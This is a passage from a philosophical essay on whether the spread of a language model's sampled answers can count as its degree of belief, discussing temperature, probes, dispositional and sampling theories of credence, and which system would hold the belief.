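If strong models treat "Is it the case that *p*?" in the same way, Hofweber and colleagues' formula would return 0.98 for a model whose degree of belief is 0.6. It would measure the model's decision and lose most of the information about the belief behind it. Smolin and Wilder asked mainly about practical decisions, so extending their result to plain factual questions is an inference, but it fits Wagner and Abend's argument that a good answerer gives its best answer every time. Asking for a probability worked better. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over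 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses together.

The mechanism that Keeling and Street find missing would have to determine *a* and *b*. Without it, an answer share of 0.98 could come from a credence of 0.98 or 0.6.

Base models' answer frequencies often match their accuracy, but this doesn't show that the models have beliefs, because training would produce the match either way. Keeling and Street raise a similar doubt about probes that detect from a network's hidden states whether a statement is true. Such a probe could succeed even if it were picking up desires, provided the model's desires happened to be correlated with the truth.

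### Whether the model uses its own uncertainty

The spread of answers may belong to the model whether or not it is a degree of belief. Three natural criteria for this are that the spread depends on the weights, that it persists when the sampling procedure changes, and that the system uses it.

The spread of sampled answers depends on the model's weights, since at fixed sampling settings the differences in spread between questions come from the logits. This dependence isn't enough to make the spread a degree of belief, because the average length of a model's responses also depends on its weights, and nobody would call that a degree of belief.

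A more demanding test is whether the probability stays the same when the procedure changes, and the result depends on which procedure changes. Very different sampling methods recover the same probability of 0.6 for A if they all take temperature 1 as the standard. Rewording the question can change the probability, and so can replacing an open question with a yes-or-no one. The distribution is stable for one exact prompt, but a belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should not depend on which of two equivalent questions someone asks.

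Use is the hardest criterion to meet. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers commonly require a representation both to carry information and to guide what the system does. Researchers have shown both for grammar, where they can detect from a network's hidden states whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and erasing that information causes the network to make more errors in verb agreement. Using probes, Kossen and colleagues found that hidden states carry some information about the spread of a model's answers before it answers. To show that the model uses this information, an experimenter would have to alter it and find, for example, that the model hedges less or stops asking for help.

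A model has no access to its other runs, so when it writes A, it has no record that three of the last ten wrote B. It also doesn't receive its own next-token probabilities, because only the chosen token goes back into its input. Later passes can draw on the vectors used to compute those probabilities, so an internal estimate of uncertainty could guide the rest of the response. But that estimate would exist within one run, and the share of runs giving each answer would at best be evidence of it.

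A system that includes a model can meet the criterion more easily than the model alone. In the routing method that Pishehvar and colleagues studied, the combined system uses the spread of a small model's answers to decide whether to consult a larger model, although the small model does not use that spread.

### Credence as a disposition

A defender of the model's credences can reply that this requirement is too strict, because many mental states seem to be dispositions, and one can have a disposition without consulting it. A glass can be fragile even if it has never broken and contains no record of how it would break. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep. Similarly, a model could have a credence of 0.6 in A because of what it would do over many runs, even if it runs only once.

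The reply shows that a credence need not be a stored number the system looks up. But a tendency to produce an answer isn't enough for belief. A loaded die can be disposed to land on six 60% of the time without believing anything. A person who is 60% sure of A would also accept some bets and refuse others, hedge when asked, look for more information if the question mattered, and adjust their confidence as evidence came in. If a credence is a disposition, it is the common basis of all of these.

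In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues used token probabilities to measure a model's confidence before and after it received evidence, and how strongly it took the evidence to favour each side. They found that the changes in confidence fitted Bayes' theorem better in larger models. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were confident and accurate when given evidence that fitted the question, and less confident when the evidence was irrelevant. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that rules for updating beliefs apply to current models at all, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception.

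These studies and the results of Smolin and Wilder suggest that capable models have some of the dispositions that make up a credence. They don't show that the answer share measures how strong that credence is. If a model would accept bets, hedge and revise its view like a person with a credence of 0.6 in A, but answers A every time, the dispositional view implies that its credence is 0.6 and that the answer share of 100% is misleading.

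Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that a credence is a thought about how probable something is on one's evidence, rather than a disposition. On that view, a model's tendency to say A in 60% of runs wouldn't be a credence of 0.6 unless the model also had such a thought. Lennertz responds to an objection about someone who knows that the evidence either strongly supports or strongly undermines a claim, but doesn't know which. That person can apparently be about 50% confident in the claim without thinking that its probability is near 50%. A reasoning model can be in a similar position before it starts to reason, if six chains in ten will end in a near-certain "yes" and the other four in a near-certain "no".

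### Sampling inside one mind

One theory of human judgement treats sampling as part of belief. In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater propose that the brain judges how likely something is by generating examples from its internal model of a situation and registering how often that thing comes up, rather than by calculating probabilities. With unlimited samples, these judgements would obey the laws of probability. Sanborn and Chater attribute several well-known errors of judgement to people taking only a few samples.

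Suppose someone's internal model would produce A 60% of the time, and they judge A's probability from five samples. About 32% of the time, A will come up at most twice, and they will judge its probability to be 40% or less. If they judge A and an alternative, B, from separate samples, the two probabilities may add up to more than 1 even though the internal model is coherent. A Dutch book against the stated probabilities of a person or a language model therefore doesn't prove that the underlying distribution is incoherent.

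The theory gives some support to the idea that a sampling distribution can function as a credence without any stored probability. But in humans, the same mind draws the samples and forms a judgement from them, and that judgement then affects what the person says and does. When researchers sample a language model, each run produces one answer, and the researchers' own code compares the answers. A closer match would be a model that generates several possible answers within one run and adjusts its conclusion according to how they divide. Kirchhof and colleagues came close to this when they showed each model 20 of its own earlier samples, after which the models described their alternatives better.

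### Which system would have the belief

The answer to how confident the model is in A also depends on what "the model" refers to.

| What counts as the model | What it implies for A |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | A logit 0.69 above B's and 1.79 above C's, but no probability |
| The weights with softmax at temperature 1 | 0.60 |
| The deployed system, with a sampler set to 0.5 | 0.78 |

When a company sells a chatbot with a fixed temperature, the temperature is part of the deployed system, just as the weights are. Keeling and Street's worry that a user sets it from outside therefore no longer applies. The system gives answer A 78% of the time, and a customer may want to know that frequency.

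It is less plausible that lowering the temperature makes the system more confident. Suppose that, when asked how sure it is of A, the model outputs "60%" with probability 0.7 and "70%" with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, treating each figure as a single token, it outputs "60%" about 84% of the time. The lower temperature raises the share of A from 0.60 to 0.78 but slightly lowers the average stated confidence, from 63% to just under 62%. A real increase in confidence would tend to raise both. Temperature changes how consistently the system gives its most likely outputs, regardless of their content.

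The degree of belief might also belong to an individual run. Smolin and Wilder asked a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model to reason about each case without committing to a number. They collected five chains of reasoning per case, then sampled several stated probabilities after each chain. Differences between chains typically explained about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case. Answers given after one chain helped predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same chain were usually better predictors.

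They conclude that it will sometimes be useful to attribute different beliefs to different runs of the same weights. To find out how confident one run is after it has finished reasoning, an analyst would have to keep that run's reasoning in the prompt and sample from there.
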